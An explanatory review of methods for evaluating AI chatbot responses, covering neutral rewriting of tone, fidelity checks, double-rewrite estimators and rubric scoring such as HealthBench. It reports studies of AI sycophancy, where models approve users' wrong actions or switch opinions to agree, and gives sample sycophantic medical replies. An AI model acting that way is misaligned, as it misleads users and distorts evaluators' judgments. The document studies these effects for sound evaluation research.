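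*Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* tried to prevent the problem by changing the prompt. The study put 100 patients' questions to ChatGPT, ended each with an instruction to write as if it were a physician, and then removed identifying phrases from both sets of responses. This avoids some editing, but the instruction changes the response and may change its advice. An evaluator who wants to know how a deployed chatbot performs has to collect the responses it gives its users and rewrite those.

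### Human editors and AI rewriters

Unlike a fixed rule, a specialist can judge which phrases matter. In *AI in the Hot Seat*, Cicek, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI models and five early-career cardiologists twelve emergencies that might arise during treatment of a heart attack. An interventional cardiologist then edited the models' answers to match the physicians' style, removing formatting, disclaimers and conversational filler without adding, deleting or correcting any clinical information.

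Thirty experienced cardiologists scored each answer from 0 to 10. The researchers did not mention AI and told the cardiologists the study compared twelve trainees, so the cardiologists had no reason to look for a machine's style. ChatGPT scored 87.4 out of 120 and the physicians averaged 80.7. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.00 to 13.37.

That lead is only about half a point per answer, and the interval barely excludes a tie, so the editing could have affected the result. The methods section gives no count of claims that changed in editing, and Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that the editing may have affected clinical emphasis or tone. The editor also worked only on the AI answers, and so knew where they came from. An editor who knows an answer is from an AI can smooth an awkward instruction without noticing, or cut a caveat that seems typical of AI writing.

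AI rewriters can handle far more text than the cardiologist, who had 84 answers to edit. In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o neutralize about 61,000 sentences in one of their three test sets. They were studying peer review, the reports that scientists write on each other's papers. They wanted to know whether software could tell if a human or an AI had contributed the idea in a sentence, so they needed to remove stylistic clues to who had written it.

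Each sentence goes through two rewrites. The first prompt neutralizes style. It bans the first person, abbreviations, formal openers, emphatic adjectives, the passive voice, informal punctuation and modal hedges (words such as "may" and "could"), and requires 12 to 25 words. The second prompt reduces the sentence to its core idea, stated as a declarative fact of 12 to 18 words. It also bans recommendations, evaluations, comparisons and references to numbered sections or tables.

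They then counted how often the banned features still occurred.

| Feature | Original | After first prompt | After second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal hedges (% of sentences) | 23.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| First-person pronouns (% of sentences) | 7.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Passive voice (% of sentences) | 13.9 | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| Suggestions (% of sentences) | not counted | 21.0 | 16.5 |
| Average length (words) | 22.5 | 21.7 | 18.7 |

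The prompts almost eliminated hedges and first-person pronouns, but other rules worked poorly. The passive voice became more common again after the second prompt, about one sentence in six still made a suggestion, and the average sentence exceeded the maximum length. Counting features such as apologies, compliments, exclamation marks and emoji before and after rewriting therefore helps to check whether an AI rewriter has removed them. When sentences still broke a rule after the first prompt, Zou and colleagues ran only those sentences through it again, because paraphrasing the others a second time could only have added errors.

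For most evaluations, it is probably best to have a model draft the neutral rewrites and people who know the subject check them. The model should preferably not be one of those being evaluated, since it may change prose like its own less than it changes its competitors' prose.

### Prompt rules that delete substance

The peer-review prompts suit their purpose because "The authors should add ablations" and "Ablation experiments are absent from the paper" express nearly the same criticism (an ablation is a test that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes). In a response to a patient, however, the recommendation is the answer. The examples below show what could happen if an evaluator used the same rules for medical responses.

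| Rule | Original | After the rule | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations or commands | Skip the missed dose. | The patient missed a dose. | The advice |
| No modal hedges | Two doses together could make you faint. | Two doses together make people faint. | The uncertainty |
| No emphatic adjectives | Get help if you feel severe dizziness. | Get help if you feel dizzy. | The threshold for getting help |
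| No comparisons | Doubling a dose is riskier than missing one. | Doubling a dose is risky. | The reason to prefer skipping |
| No first person | I told you earlier to take two, and that was wrong. | Taking two doses is wrong. | The link to the earlier advice |
| 12 to 18 words | If you have already taken two tablets and feel faint, lie down, don't drive, and call your doctor tonight. | If you have taken two tablets and feel faint, lie down and call your doctor. | The warning about driving, and the urgency |

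A minimum length also damages rewrites. If a model must write at least twelve words, it has to make up at least ten when the original response is "Skip it."

Rules for AI responses should therefore describe what to keep as carefully as what to remove. A prompt could read:

> Rewrite this response in plain, neutral prose. Remove greetings, sympathy, compliments, jokes, emoji and statements about the writer's feelings. Keep every instruction, claim, number, reason, condition, warning and expression of doubt, in the original order and at the original strength. Keep any approval of what the user did or plans to do, and any correction of earlier advice. Keep mistakes as they are. Add nothing. If you cannot tell whether a phrase carries information, keep it.

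With this prompt, "you'll be back on track" should stay in B, and raters can decide what it claims. The rewriter also needs to see the user's question, because B's "Yes" can't be understood without it. Zou and colleagues rewrote one sentence at a time, which makes the results easy to compare with the originals. For a response to a user, it is better to rewrite the whole response at once, so that words such as "it" keep their meaning.

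The first version of a prompt rarely works well. Reber and colleagues recommend generating some rewrites, reading them, adjusting the prompt, and repeating this until the target feature changes as intended. They warn that reading the rewrites confirms the intended change much more reliably than it reveals unintended ones.

### Checking that the substance survived

A model told only to paraphrase may still add content. Zou and colleagues asked three models to paraphrase human reviews, then had GPT-4o judge whether each resulting sentence followed from the original review. GPT-4o judged that 7.6% of its own sentences followed only partly or not at all, compared with about 14% for Gemini and DeepSeek.

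If errors occurred independently at the lowest of these rates, 55% of ten-sentence responses would contain at least one error. The true rate may be lower, because the judge was a model and the final dataset has far fewer unsupported sentences than expected at these rates (57 of the 50,000 paraphrased sentences in the GPT-4o training set). Evaluators should measure the error rate of the rewriter they use.

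A fidelity check compares the claims in each response before and after rewriting. The two-person check of matched pairs in the previous section is a simple version, and a fuller one has six steps.

1. A checker who has not seen the rewrite lists everything the original claims, advises, warns against or approves of, with any conditions and reasons.
2. The checker, or a second one, makes the same kind of list for the rewrite.
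3. To find omissions, the checker takes each item from the original and asks whether the rewrite supports it fully, partly or not at all.
4. To find additions, the checker takes each item from the rewrite and asks whether the original supports it.
5. For each item that appears in both, the checker marks whether it has become more certain, less certain or neither.
6. A second person or a different model, who hasn't seen the first verdicts, reviews every doubtful item. Someone who knows the subject settles any disagreement.

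Suppose the original reads, "Skip it, unless your doctor gave you other instructions. Two doses together could make you faint." The rewrite reads, "Skip the missed dose. Two doses together cause fainting. Ask a pharmacist if you are unsure." This rewrite makes three errors, even though it sounds sensible: it drops the exception for a doctor's instructions, presents a possible effect as certain, and adds advice to ask a pharmacist.

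| Original | Rewrite | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the missed dose | Skip the missed dose | Same |
| Exception if the doctor gave other instructions | (none) | Omission |
| Two doses together could cause fainting | Two doses together cause fainting | More certain |
| (none) | Ask a pharmacist if unsure | Addition |

An evaluator can use the judging prompt that Zou and colleagues used for the fourth step. Given the source and one new sentence, a model classifies the sentence as fully supported, partly supported or not supported by the source, and briefly explains why. But this only checks whether the original supports the rewrite. A rewrite that consisted only of "Two doses together could make you faint" would pass, because the original supports that sentence. To find the missing advice, the evaluator has to run the prompt again with the two texts swapped.

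Testing in both directions should also reveal changes in certainty. "Two doses cause fainting" does not follow from "two doses could cause fainting", so the test for additions should flag a claim that has become stronger, and the test for omissions should flag one that has become weaker. A lenient judge may accept either change, so certainty should be checked in a separate step.

A model can check every response, and people can then review the responses it flags and a random sample of those it passes. If people find no errors in a random sample of 60 passed responses, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all passed responses contain an error that people would catch.

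It is better to repair a failed rewrite than to drop it. Rewrites are most likely to fail on long responses with many conditions, so if one model writes more of those, dropping the failures would change which of its responses the raters see. The evaluator should also compare failure rates between models, because a rewriter that omits 2% of one model's warnings and 10% of another's would bias the comparison even if its average failure rate were low.

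### Rewriting the plain responses too

Rewriting the warm responses but not the plain ones removes one bias and introduces another, because only the warm responses get the corrected spelling and other tidying that come with a rewrite.

In an invented example, raters score the accuracy of 100 responses to similar questions, 80 originally warm and 20 originally plain. A model rewrites each response in the opposite tone, then rewrites the result in the original tone.

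| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally warm (80) | 3.6 | 3.4 (now plain) | 3.9 (warm again) |
| Originally plain (20) | 3.0 | 3.7 (now warm) | 3.3 (plain again) |

If the evaluator neutralizes only the warm responses, they score 3.4 and the untouched plain ones score 3.0, so the warm responses appear better by 0.4. But putting the plain responses through the rewriter and returning them to their original tone raises their score from 3.0 to 3.3. The difference between the two rewritten sets is only 0.1, and the other 0.3 comes from the rewriter tidying the text.

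Both of the main examples above edited only the AI text. In the cardiology study, any clarity the editor added, or emphasis the editor removed, therefore affected the AI responses but not the human ones. Zou and colleagues left the human reviews unchanged to preserve genuine human writing. In an evaluation with human raters, the same choice would let raters learn that the flat, uniform sentences came from a model.

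Using the same prompt to rewrite every response helps, but the model may barely change a response that is already plain, leaving its spelling mistakes in place. Having the model make a plain response warm and then plain again forces it to rewrite the whole text. Each extra rewrite may lose something from the original, so the evaluator might do this only when comparing the texts shows that the model hardly changed the plain responses.

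### Measuring warmth with double rewrites

The same table shows how RATE, the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues, estimates the effect of warmth itself. Let y be a response, Re(y, 1) its warm rewrite, Re(y, 0) its plain rewrite and R the score. There are n₁ warm originals and n₀ plain ones. The estimator is

T₁ = average over warm originals of R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

T₀ = average over plain originals of R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

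effect of warmth = (n₁ × T₁ + n₀ × T₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

None of the three lines uses the original score. As with the matched pairs, every difference is between two rewrites, so the effect of the tidying cancels out. In the example, T₁ is 3.9 − 3.4 = 0.5 and T₀ is 3.7 − 3.3 = 0.4, which gives an effect of (80 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.4) / 100 = 0.48 points.

Comparing originals with single rewrites would give 3.6 − 3.4 = 0.2 for the warm responses and 3.7 − 3.0 = 0.7 for the plain ones, or 0.30 overall. Tidying makes the effect look smaller when the model removes warmth and larger when the model adds it. The two errors would cancel if the groups were the same size, but most responses here were originally warm, so the overall estimate is too low.

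Reber and colleagues tested the method on a case where they expected the true effect to be about zero. They added spelling mistakes only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much beginning with a vowel affected the score from a reward model, a model that predicts human preferences in RLHF. One misspelled review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would wrongly attribute a 2-point loss to the vowel, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as they added more mistakes, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

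Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost roughly $60 with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Human ratings will cost far more than the rewriting. No rater should see two versions of the same response, because that would reveal what the study is about. The estimator needs no ratings of the originals, but collecting some provides a useful check. If the second rewrite restored the response exactly, it would score the same as the original on average, so a gap such as the one between 3.6 and 3.9 shows that the rewriter changed something besides warmth.

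The original and its rewrites can receive similar scores even when a fact has changed. In another of the film reviews, the writer's girlfriend had brought a film to watch. GPT-4o had to make the review begin with a vowel, and changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend". When it reversed the change, it wrote "My ex-girlfriend". The reward model scored the three versions −5.2, −5.2 and −5.1, so comparing the scores would not have revealed the error. In the same way, a medical response could lose a warning in the first rewrite and still lack it in the second. The estimate of warmth could still be correct, but raters would be judging a more dangerous response than the one the model wrote. An evaluator who rewrites twice therefore has to compare the claims in both rewrites with those in the original.

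## What neutral rewriting removes and what it damages

A neutral rewrite can only remove a bias that comes from wording. How much it improves ratings depends on how strongly wording influenced the raters and on what else the rewrite removes along with the tone. The best evidence on wording comes from experiments that vary the tone of a response separately from its approval of the user.

### Approval outweighs tone

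Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models approve of what users do. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. Study 2a comes closest to testing neutral rewriting. Its 804 participants imagined that they had written one of four such posts. In one, the writer announced a pregnancy at Christmas in the home of a sister-in-law who had miscarried three weeks earlier. Each participant read one reply, which told them they were in the right or in the wrong. It was written in either a neutral, machine-like style or a warm, human-like one. GPT-4o produced the warm replies by rewriting the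 neutral ones in the tone of a close friend, the reverse of neutral rewriting.

Participants then rated the reply's quality from 1 to 7. Approval raised the rating by 0.64 points (95% interval 0.30 to 0.97). Style had no significant main effect on any of the six outcomes after correction for multiple tests, and it interacted with approval on only one, moral trust (the belief that the AI is honest and well-meaning).

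The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reports the full regression. Adding up its coefficients shows how each kind of reply compared with a neutral, critical one.

| Reply | Quality | Moral trust | Belief in being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Critical, warm | +0.26 | +0.41 | +0.15 |
| Approving, neutral | +0.64 | +0.61 | +2.07 |
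| Approving, warm | +0.48 | +0.39 | +2.15 |

The 0.64 is therefore the effect of approval among neutral replies. Among warm replies it was only 0.48 − 0.26 = 0.22. If these estimates are right, rewriting the warm replies neutrally would have nearly tripled the advantage of sycophancy. They may not be, because the interval for the interaction runs from −0.90 to 0.05 and so includes no difference at all. The pattern is firmer for moral trust, which approval raised by 0.61 in neutral replies and hardly changed in warm ones. (The journal article puts that interaction at −0.57 and the preprint at −0.63, but the conclusion is the same with either.)

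Neutral rewriting is unlikely to remove sycophancy. A faithful rewriter keeps approval as part of the substance, and raters who like being told they are right will like the plain version too. Errors also remain, including the extra ones that Ibrahim and colleagues found in models trained to be warm.

Study 3 found a similar result in live conversation, where 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Both versions of the chatbot had instructions to be polite, respectful and empathic, but one treated the user's actions as justified and the other as unjustified. People rated the approving version 0.46 points higher for quality. They also came away 1.03 points more convinced that they were right and 0.49 points less willing to make amends.

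The experiments did not include replies that took no side. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read such replies as tacit approval. Removing mild criticism as if it were only tone could therefore make a critical response seem approving.

### Effects that study 2a could have missed

The results don't rule out an effect of warmth on ratings. Each participant saw only one reply, so differences in scores could reflect how generous the raters were rather than the replies themselves. Each of the four groups had about 200 people, and the published intervals imply that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.47 points between two groups. Detecting the 0.26 points that warmth added to ratings of critical replies with the same probability would take about 660 people per group.

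Pooling the approving and critical replies gives a more precise estimate of warmth's average effect, about 0.05 points, with an interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.28. So study 2a is good evidence against a large average effect on quality ratings in these four scenarios, but a small effect can still determine which of two similarly rated replies scores higher. If warmth adds 0.26 points, a randomly chosen rating of a warm reply would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a plain one about 54% of the time.

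A side-by-side test may magnify the effect, since the rater can see what differs. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) had AI models rate tweets in conventional and unconventional spelling. GPT-4o rated the two versions an average of 24.6 points apart in formality when given both together, and 6.3 points apart when given them separately. For Claude the increase was smaller, from 22.3 to 26.4. People may show the same pattern, in which case a study of single responses would understate the bias in a leaderboard that uses pairwise choice.

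Another experiment did find that warmth affected how competent a model seemed. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), participants rated a moderately warm model 0.44 points more competent than a minimally warm one, and increasing warmth further had no significant additional effect. Varying the model's actual competence had a far larger effect, of up to 2.97 points. Participants also rated the more competent versions about a point warmer, as the halo effect would predict.

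The replies in study 2a also differed in content as well as style. The neutral critical reply to the pregnancy post said that such insensitivity was probably why the sister-in-law did not feel close to the family. The warm version omitted this criticism, said that the news "might have felt a bit insensitive", and added that the writer would handle things better next time. Part of the 0.26 may therefore reflect a preference for milder criticism rather than a warmer tone. Participants also judged overall quality from the position of the person receiving advice, so independent raters asked about accuracy could show more or less warmth bias.

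### When a neutral tone hides a change of opinion

The result on moral trust suggests that warmth can make approval look suspicious. Similarly, a May 2026 University of Florida news item, *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, reports that people grew sceptical of a chatbot that both adopted their opinions and complimented them, but that its shifts of opinion often seemed authentic without the compliments.

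In a small experiment reported in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots built on GPT-4o. Two chatbots kept presenting both sides, while the other two moved to the user's side once the user stated an opinion. Within each pair, one chatbot praised the user and the other avoided praise and emotion. Participants then rated how authentic their chatbot seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

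Among the chatbots that gave praise, the balanced one scored 4.03 and the one that changed sides scored 3.55. Among the neutral chatbots, the balanced one scored lower, at 3.71 compared with 4.09. The interaction was statistically significant (p = .033). However, the reported standard errors imply a confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.95 for the 0.38 difference between the neutral chatbots, so the evidence for that difference is weak on its own.

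The difference in tone was also slight. On a combined scale of how warm, friendly and complimentary the chatbot seemed, the praising chatbots scored 4.97 and the neutral ones 4.81. Sun and Wang report this gap as significant, which is hard to reconcile with their standard errors of 0.11. The neutral chatbots were also told to be professional and concise, so formality may explain some of the result. The conversations did not change people's average opinion of self-driving cars. Among those who already leaned one way, 72.9% kept or strengthened their view after talking to the neutral chatbot that changed sides, compared with 67.9% for the praising one. With about 56 people in each condition, that gap amounts to two or three people.

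Even so, the two experiments found effects in the same direction, and there is a plausible explanation. Excessive praise warns a rater that the response may have been written to please. A rater may well distrust the reply "What a brilliant idea! You know your body best, so take both tablets tonight." A neutral rewrite turns it into "Taking both tablets tonight is a sound decision, because patients know their own bodies," which is equally bad advice but sounds like a considered opinion.

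Neutral rewriting could strengthen sycophancy's influence on raters if a neutral tone makes an adviser seem more objective. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether it does, but in their Study 2b, participants who saw the adviser as more objective responded more strongly to its approval. The extra effect was 0.72 points on believing they were right and 0.52 on being unwilling to make amends. The researchers measured perceived objectivity and did not assign it, so people who were already inclined to accept the approval may simply have called the adviser objective.

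### Guesses about who wrote a response

Study 2b mainly aimed to separate the effect of the text from that of its supposed author. It gave 801 people the neutral replies from study 2a and told them either a person or an AI had written them. People who believed a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher, coincidentally the same as the effect of approval in study 2a. Their moral trust was 1.09 points higher. The label did not change how far the reply persuaded them that they were in the right.

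Raters normally give answers extra credit for having a human author. Neutral rewriting does not remove this bias if raters know the source, and if they don't, it may encourage them to guess. Many people expect flat, uniform prose from a machine, so human answers rewritten in that style could lose the extra credit. If every response comes from an AI, the evaluator can tell raters so, and the label then affects all the responses alike.

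The effect of a label varies with the material. Ruben and colleagues also found that people rated a reply as more empathic if they believed a doctor had written it, and they gave the highest ratings to a chatbot's replies labelled as a doctor's. But in *LLM or Human?* (2026), people who were told how much a language model had contributed to a research abstract trusted the abstract more than people who were told nothing. This was true whether a human wrote the abstract, a model wrote it, or a model edited a human's text. Raters may give lower scores when they are left to wonder about the source, so the evaluator should give them all the same information.

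### A blinding check that failed

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) checked whether removing an obvious clue prevents raters from identifying where a response came from. They tested AI systems on 50 questions about a German clinical guideline for mouth cancer. Some systems answered from what they had learned in training, while others could retrieve passages of the guideline first.

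In the first round, three surgeons scored 900 responses from six systems without knowing which system wrote each one. The custom version of ChatGPT with access to the guideline scored highest for accuracy, at 3.80 out of 5. But it cited the guideline in 89.3% of its responses, and no other system cited it in more than 25.3%, so the surgeons could easily have recognized it.

For a second round, the researchers ran five models both with and without the guideline, which produced 500 responses. Three other systems produced another 150. A program deleted every citation and every reference to the source, and a manual check of 50 responses found no change to the clinical content. The three surgeons scored all 650 responses. For the 500 from the five models, they also guessed whether the model had used the guideline, and 98.5% of their 1,498 guesses were right, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

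Length remained a clue to which responses were written with the guideline. Those responses averaged 264 words and the others 484. The response written with the guideline was longer in only 4% of the 250 pairs, so anyone comparing the two could have identified it 96% of the time by picking the shorter one. The surgeons saw the responses in random order and not as pairs, which makes length less useful, but it would still have helped.

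Vollmer and colleagues also suggest a deeper reason, which is that responses based on the guideline are more complete and better supported, and an expert recognizes good content however plainly it is written. They acknowledge that this is a hypothesis, and greater accuracy cannot explain the whole result. For the two strongest models, DeepSeek and GPT-5, an AI judge found that the guideline raised accuracy by only 0.36 and 0.30 points, and neither gain was statistically significant. Even if all of the roughly 22 wrong guesses concerned these two models, the surgeons would still have been right about 96% of the time on responses that differed little in accuracy.

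Raters may have recognized something in the content other than its accuracy, such as the guideline's own phrases or its grading of recommendations. In the first round they saw each response beside a model answer taken from the guideline. If they had that answer in the second round too, they could have noticed which responses resembled it. To separate these explanations, researchers could rewrite all responses to match in length and wording, then compare guesses on responses with equal accuracy scores. If raters could still tell them apart, the clue would have to be in the content.

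Raters can sometimes still identify the source of a response after it has been rewritten. If they recognize it by its sentence length, the neutralization was incomplete, but if they recognize it by its better advice, no rewrite could hide the source without removing the quality the evaluator wants to measure. In both cases, the raters' expectations about the source may affect their scores. Asking them which clue they used takes little effort and would show whether further rewriting might help.

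### What the changed scores can support

The custom ChatGPT's score rose from 3.80 in the first round to 4.78 in the second, when its responses no longer included citations. The surgeons scored the second round separately, months later and under different conditions, so the rise isn't good evidence that citations had lowered the score. Vollmer and colleagues rightly compare scores only within a round.

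The surgeons seem to have become more generous towards all the responses, although the researchers describe the rise as consistent with raters expecting more of those that used the guideline. In the first round, the four models without any access to the guideline or other literature averaged 2.66. The second round's overall average was 4.41, and access to the guideline added 0.61, so the same four models must have averaged about 3.7 or more without it. Their scores therefore rose by at least as much as the custom ChatGPT's did, and an expectation that favoured the guideline would not have raised them.

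The evidence within the second round is better. The surgeons rated responses written with guideline access 0.61 points higher (0.49 to 0.74). The AI judge, which did not know which responses had used the guideline, rated them 0.64 points higher (0.47 to 0.80), or 0.48 after allowing for length. This agreement makes it likely that much of the gain was real. It cannot show that the surgeons were unbiased, because the researchers had validated the judge against the same surgeons. The surgeons' very high agreement with one another cannot show this either, since three people with the same expectation would also agree.

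The surgeons would have had to score cited and uncited copies in the same round for the researchers to measure the effect of removing the citations. Other studies also lack this comparison. For *Information Quality and Semantic Stability of AI Chatbot Responses*, a researcher removed emojis, formatting marks and the chatbots' statements about themselves from answers about dentures. Five specialists scored the cleaned copies, but nobody scored the originals.

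No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured both the bias removed and the signal lost when people rate the same responses before and after neutralization. An evaluator who needs those two figures has to measure them, using matched pairs and planted-error pairs. Research on rewriting for other purposes gives some idea of what rewriting can lose.

### Four things a rewrite can lose

Neutral rewriting can remove calibrated doubt, which is doubt that matches the strength of the evidence. Suppose one response about a missed dose reads, "Skip it. That's the usual advice this close to your next dose, but some medicines have their own rule, so check the leaflet." Another reads, "Skip it. That's the rule for every medicine." The second is overconfident and wrong. If a rewriter treats both explanations as padding, each response becomes "Skip the missed dose". Raters would then choose each one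 half the time, which would look fair even though the rewrite had removed the difference they needed to judge.

A subtler change in confidence can also move scores. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) rewrote how scientific papers framed their evidence and the scope of their claims, then had AI reviewers score them. For each kind of framing, the favourable version scored higher than the unfavourable one on more than 100 of 120 manuscripts. Papers that people had rated highly were not consistently less affected. The effect on human raters could be smaller, but a rewriter that makes every claim sound equally certain changes every response in this way.

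A neutral rewrite can lose urgency even if it keeps every fact. An original response might open with "Call an ambulance now if your lips or face swell" before addressing a missed dose. A rewrite might read, "The patient should skip the missed dose. Swelling of the lips or face requires an ambulance." The rewrite puts the warning second and turns the instruction to call an ambulance into a general statement.

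*VEILED-SH* (2026) measured a loss of this kind in messages about self-harm. AI models rewrote forum posts as messages people might send to a counsellor, a search box or a triage service. After automated checks, two of the researchers reviewed 270 rewrites and estimated that 10.1% failed to preserve how severe the situation was (interval 6.3% to 14.4%). The average mark for factual fidelity was still 4.13 out of 5. The reviewers agreed only modestly on which rewrites had failed, and the texts were users' messages rather than AI responses. But the result suggests that a fidelity check needs a separate question about urgency, such as "What would the reader do first?"

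Rewriting can make a response clearer or less clear. If a response gives three numbered steps for getting back on schedule, a rule against formatting would run them together into one paragraph. Perhaps more often, the rewriter improves muddled prose. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts by human authors with versions by a model instructed to improve them. They tended to prefer the model's versions, most of all for clarity and excitement, even though those who commented on AI writing generally disliked it. They still preferred the original in a substantial share of cases. A model told to neutralize text may improve its clarity less. If it does improve clarity, a response that no patient could have followed gets credit for the rewriter's prose, and a model that wrote clearly loses its advantage. Where clarity matters, raters should judge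 it on the originals.

Finally, the tone may be what the user asked for. If someone writes, "Help me tell my mother, gently, that she can't manage her own tablets any more", a neutral rewrite of the response might be "The user's mother is no longer able to manage her medication." This keeps the information but is useless to someone who needs a gentle way to say it. The same problem arises whenever a response needs to be kind. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, three clinicians graded 314 replies to patients, half from a care team and half from a chatbot. The care team did better on completeness, correctness and clarity, and the chatbot did better on empathy. Neutralizing the replies would have removed the chatbot's only advantage, which is acceptable only if the score is meant to measure just the soundness of the advice.

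## Scoring substance and manner separately with rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points, that raters use to score each response. It changes the question raters answer without altering the response. When substance and manner are scored separately, a chatbot that gives weaker advice more kindly can earn credit for its kindness without raising its score for advice.

Warmth influences raters most when they have to give a whole response a single score. When asked "How good is this answer?", they may count everything they noticed, including the sympathy. A rubric can instead ask "Does the response tell the user to skip the missed dose?" Raters can answer that from the text, and two who disagree can point to the sentence. Whoever wrote the criterion has already read the medication leaflet, so raters only have to look for the statement, not check whether it is true.

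Naming a type of fault in a rubric isn't enough by itself. Hosking and colleagues asked specifically about factual errors, and tone still affected raters' judgments. With an item like "Contains a factual error," the rater has to do the research and may skip it when an answer sounds right.

### Writing the criteria

The evaluator should write the criteria before reading any responses, because someone who has just read a charming response may write criteria that reward whatever it contains. A leaflet, a clinical guideline or an expert's list of what the answer needs is a safer starting point. The evaluator can try the criteria on a few responses from outside the evaluation, reword any criteria that raters misread, and then make no further changes.

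*CLR-voyance* (2026), a paper on AI support for decisions about hospital patients, includes rules for writing criteria. Each criterion must make sense by itself and be either met or not met. It carries a whole number of points between −10 and +10 and belongs to one category, such as accuracy or communication quality. A criterion with negative points describes something that can be present in the response, such as "Mentions wrong medication". Raters then tick a criterion only when they find what it describes, and they don't have to interpret double negatives such as "does not fail to warn".

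Manner should have its own criteria even if the evaluator plans to ignore those scores. Raters who liked a response's kindness and have nowhere to record it may score its advice more generously. Raters should also not see how many points each criterion is worth or a running total, because they might be lenient on the last few criteria if a likeable response seems headed for a low score.

The usual formula, which *CLR-voyance* also uses, is

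score = (sum of points for the criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

with results below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest limit. The evaluator can apply it to the substance criteria and the manner criteria separately.

### A rubric for the missed dose

The table scores responses A and B from the missed-dose example on eight criteria, using illustrative points. It also scores a third response, C: "I'm so sorry, that's easily done on a busy morning, and I really care about you getting this right. Skip the one you missed."

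| Criterion | Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to skip the missed dose | +8 | +8 | 0 | +8 |
| Tells the user to take the next dose at the usual time | +5 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Says where to check, such as the leaflet or a pharmacist | +4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives a reason not to take two doses together | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tells the user to take two doses together, or allows it | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
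| Claims that a double dose makes up for the missed one | −5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Manner: expresses sympathy | +3 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Manner: says that missing a dose is easily done | +3 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| **Substance score** (out of 20 points) | | 0.65 | 0 | 0.40 |
| **Manner score** (out of 6 points) | | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score on all eight** (out of 26 points) | | 0.50 | 0 | 0.54 |

C doesn't mention the next dose, so it scores below A on substance, but it scores above A when all eight criteria are counted. C leads whenever the manner criteria are worth more than 5 points in total, so whoever sets the points decides which response wins. If a high score is supposed to mean that a patient could safely follow the response, the evaluator should rank the responses on substance and report the manner scores alongside.

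B scores 0 on both versions because the formula sets negative scores to 0. Without that floor, its substance score would be −15/20, or −0.75. A response that said only "I can't help with that" would also score 0, although it is much less dangerous. The evaluator should therefore also report how many responses met each negative criterion.

One vague criterion can undo the separation. Suppose the evaluator adds "Is helpful" to the substance criteria, worth 5 points, and raters tick it for the kind C but not for the curt A. Both responses now score 13/25, or 0.52, so A loses its lead even though no manner criterion was counted. If "Is helpful" were worth 10 points, C would win by 0.60 to 0.43. Nothing in the text could prove these raters wrong. If "helpful" is meant to cover something the other criteria miss, such as advice on what to do after two missed doses, the evaluator should write that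 instead.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, applies this approach to 5,000 conversations about health. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) count 48,562 different criteria, or about ten per conversation. An AI grader usually decides whether a response meets each criterion, without seeing how many points that criterion is worth.

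In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain the scoring and apply the formula above to responses from their own company's medical assistant. In one example, the user has a patient with haemophilia whose blood pressure keeps dropping after a large joint bleed. A response earns 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it fails to direct the user to emergency help. The assistant's response mentioned fluids but met neither of the other positive criteria, and it lost 10 points for not directing the user to emergency help. Its total was 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25, which gives a score of 0.

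This rubric counts one omission twice, so a response that never mentions emergency help scores 20 points lower than one that opens with it. That may be right for a life-threatening bleed, but an evaluator should choose the double counting deliberately. A rubric can also reward urgency and order, as the first criterion does, and neutral rewriting easily loses both.

Another of their examples is less convincing. The assistant's note on a man with raised blood pressure received full marks on two criteria, one of which was "Factually correct and safe, complete response". That criterion combines three judgments, and a rater with a good general impression could tick it without checking any of them.

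HealthBench assigns each criterion to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Communication quality covers whether a response is clear, well organized and suited to what the user can understand. It is mostly about clarity and less about warmth. Evaluators can report it separately, but it counts towards the overall score, so that score does not measure substance alone.

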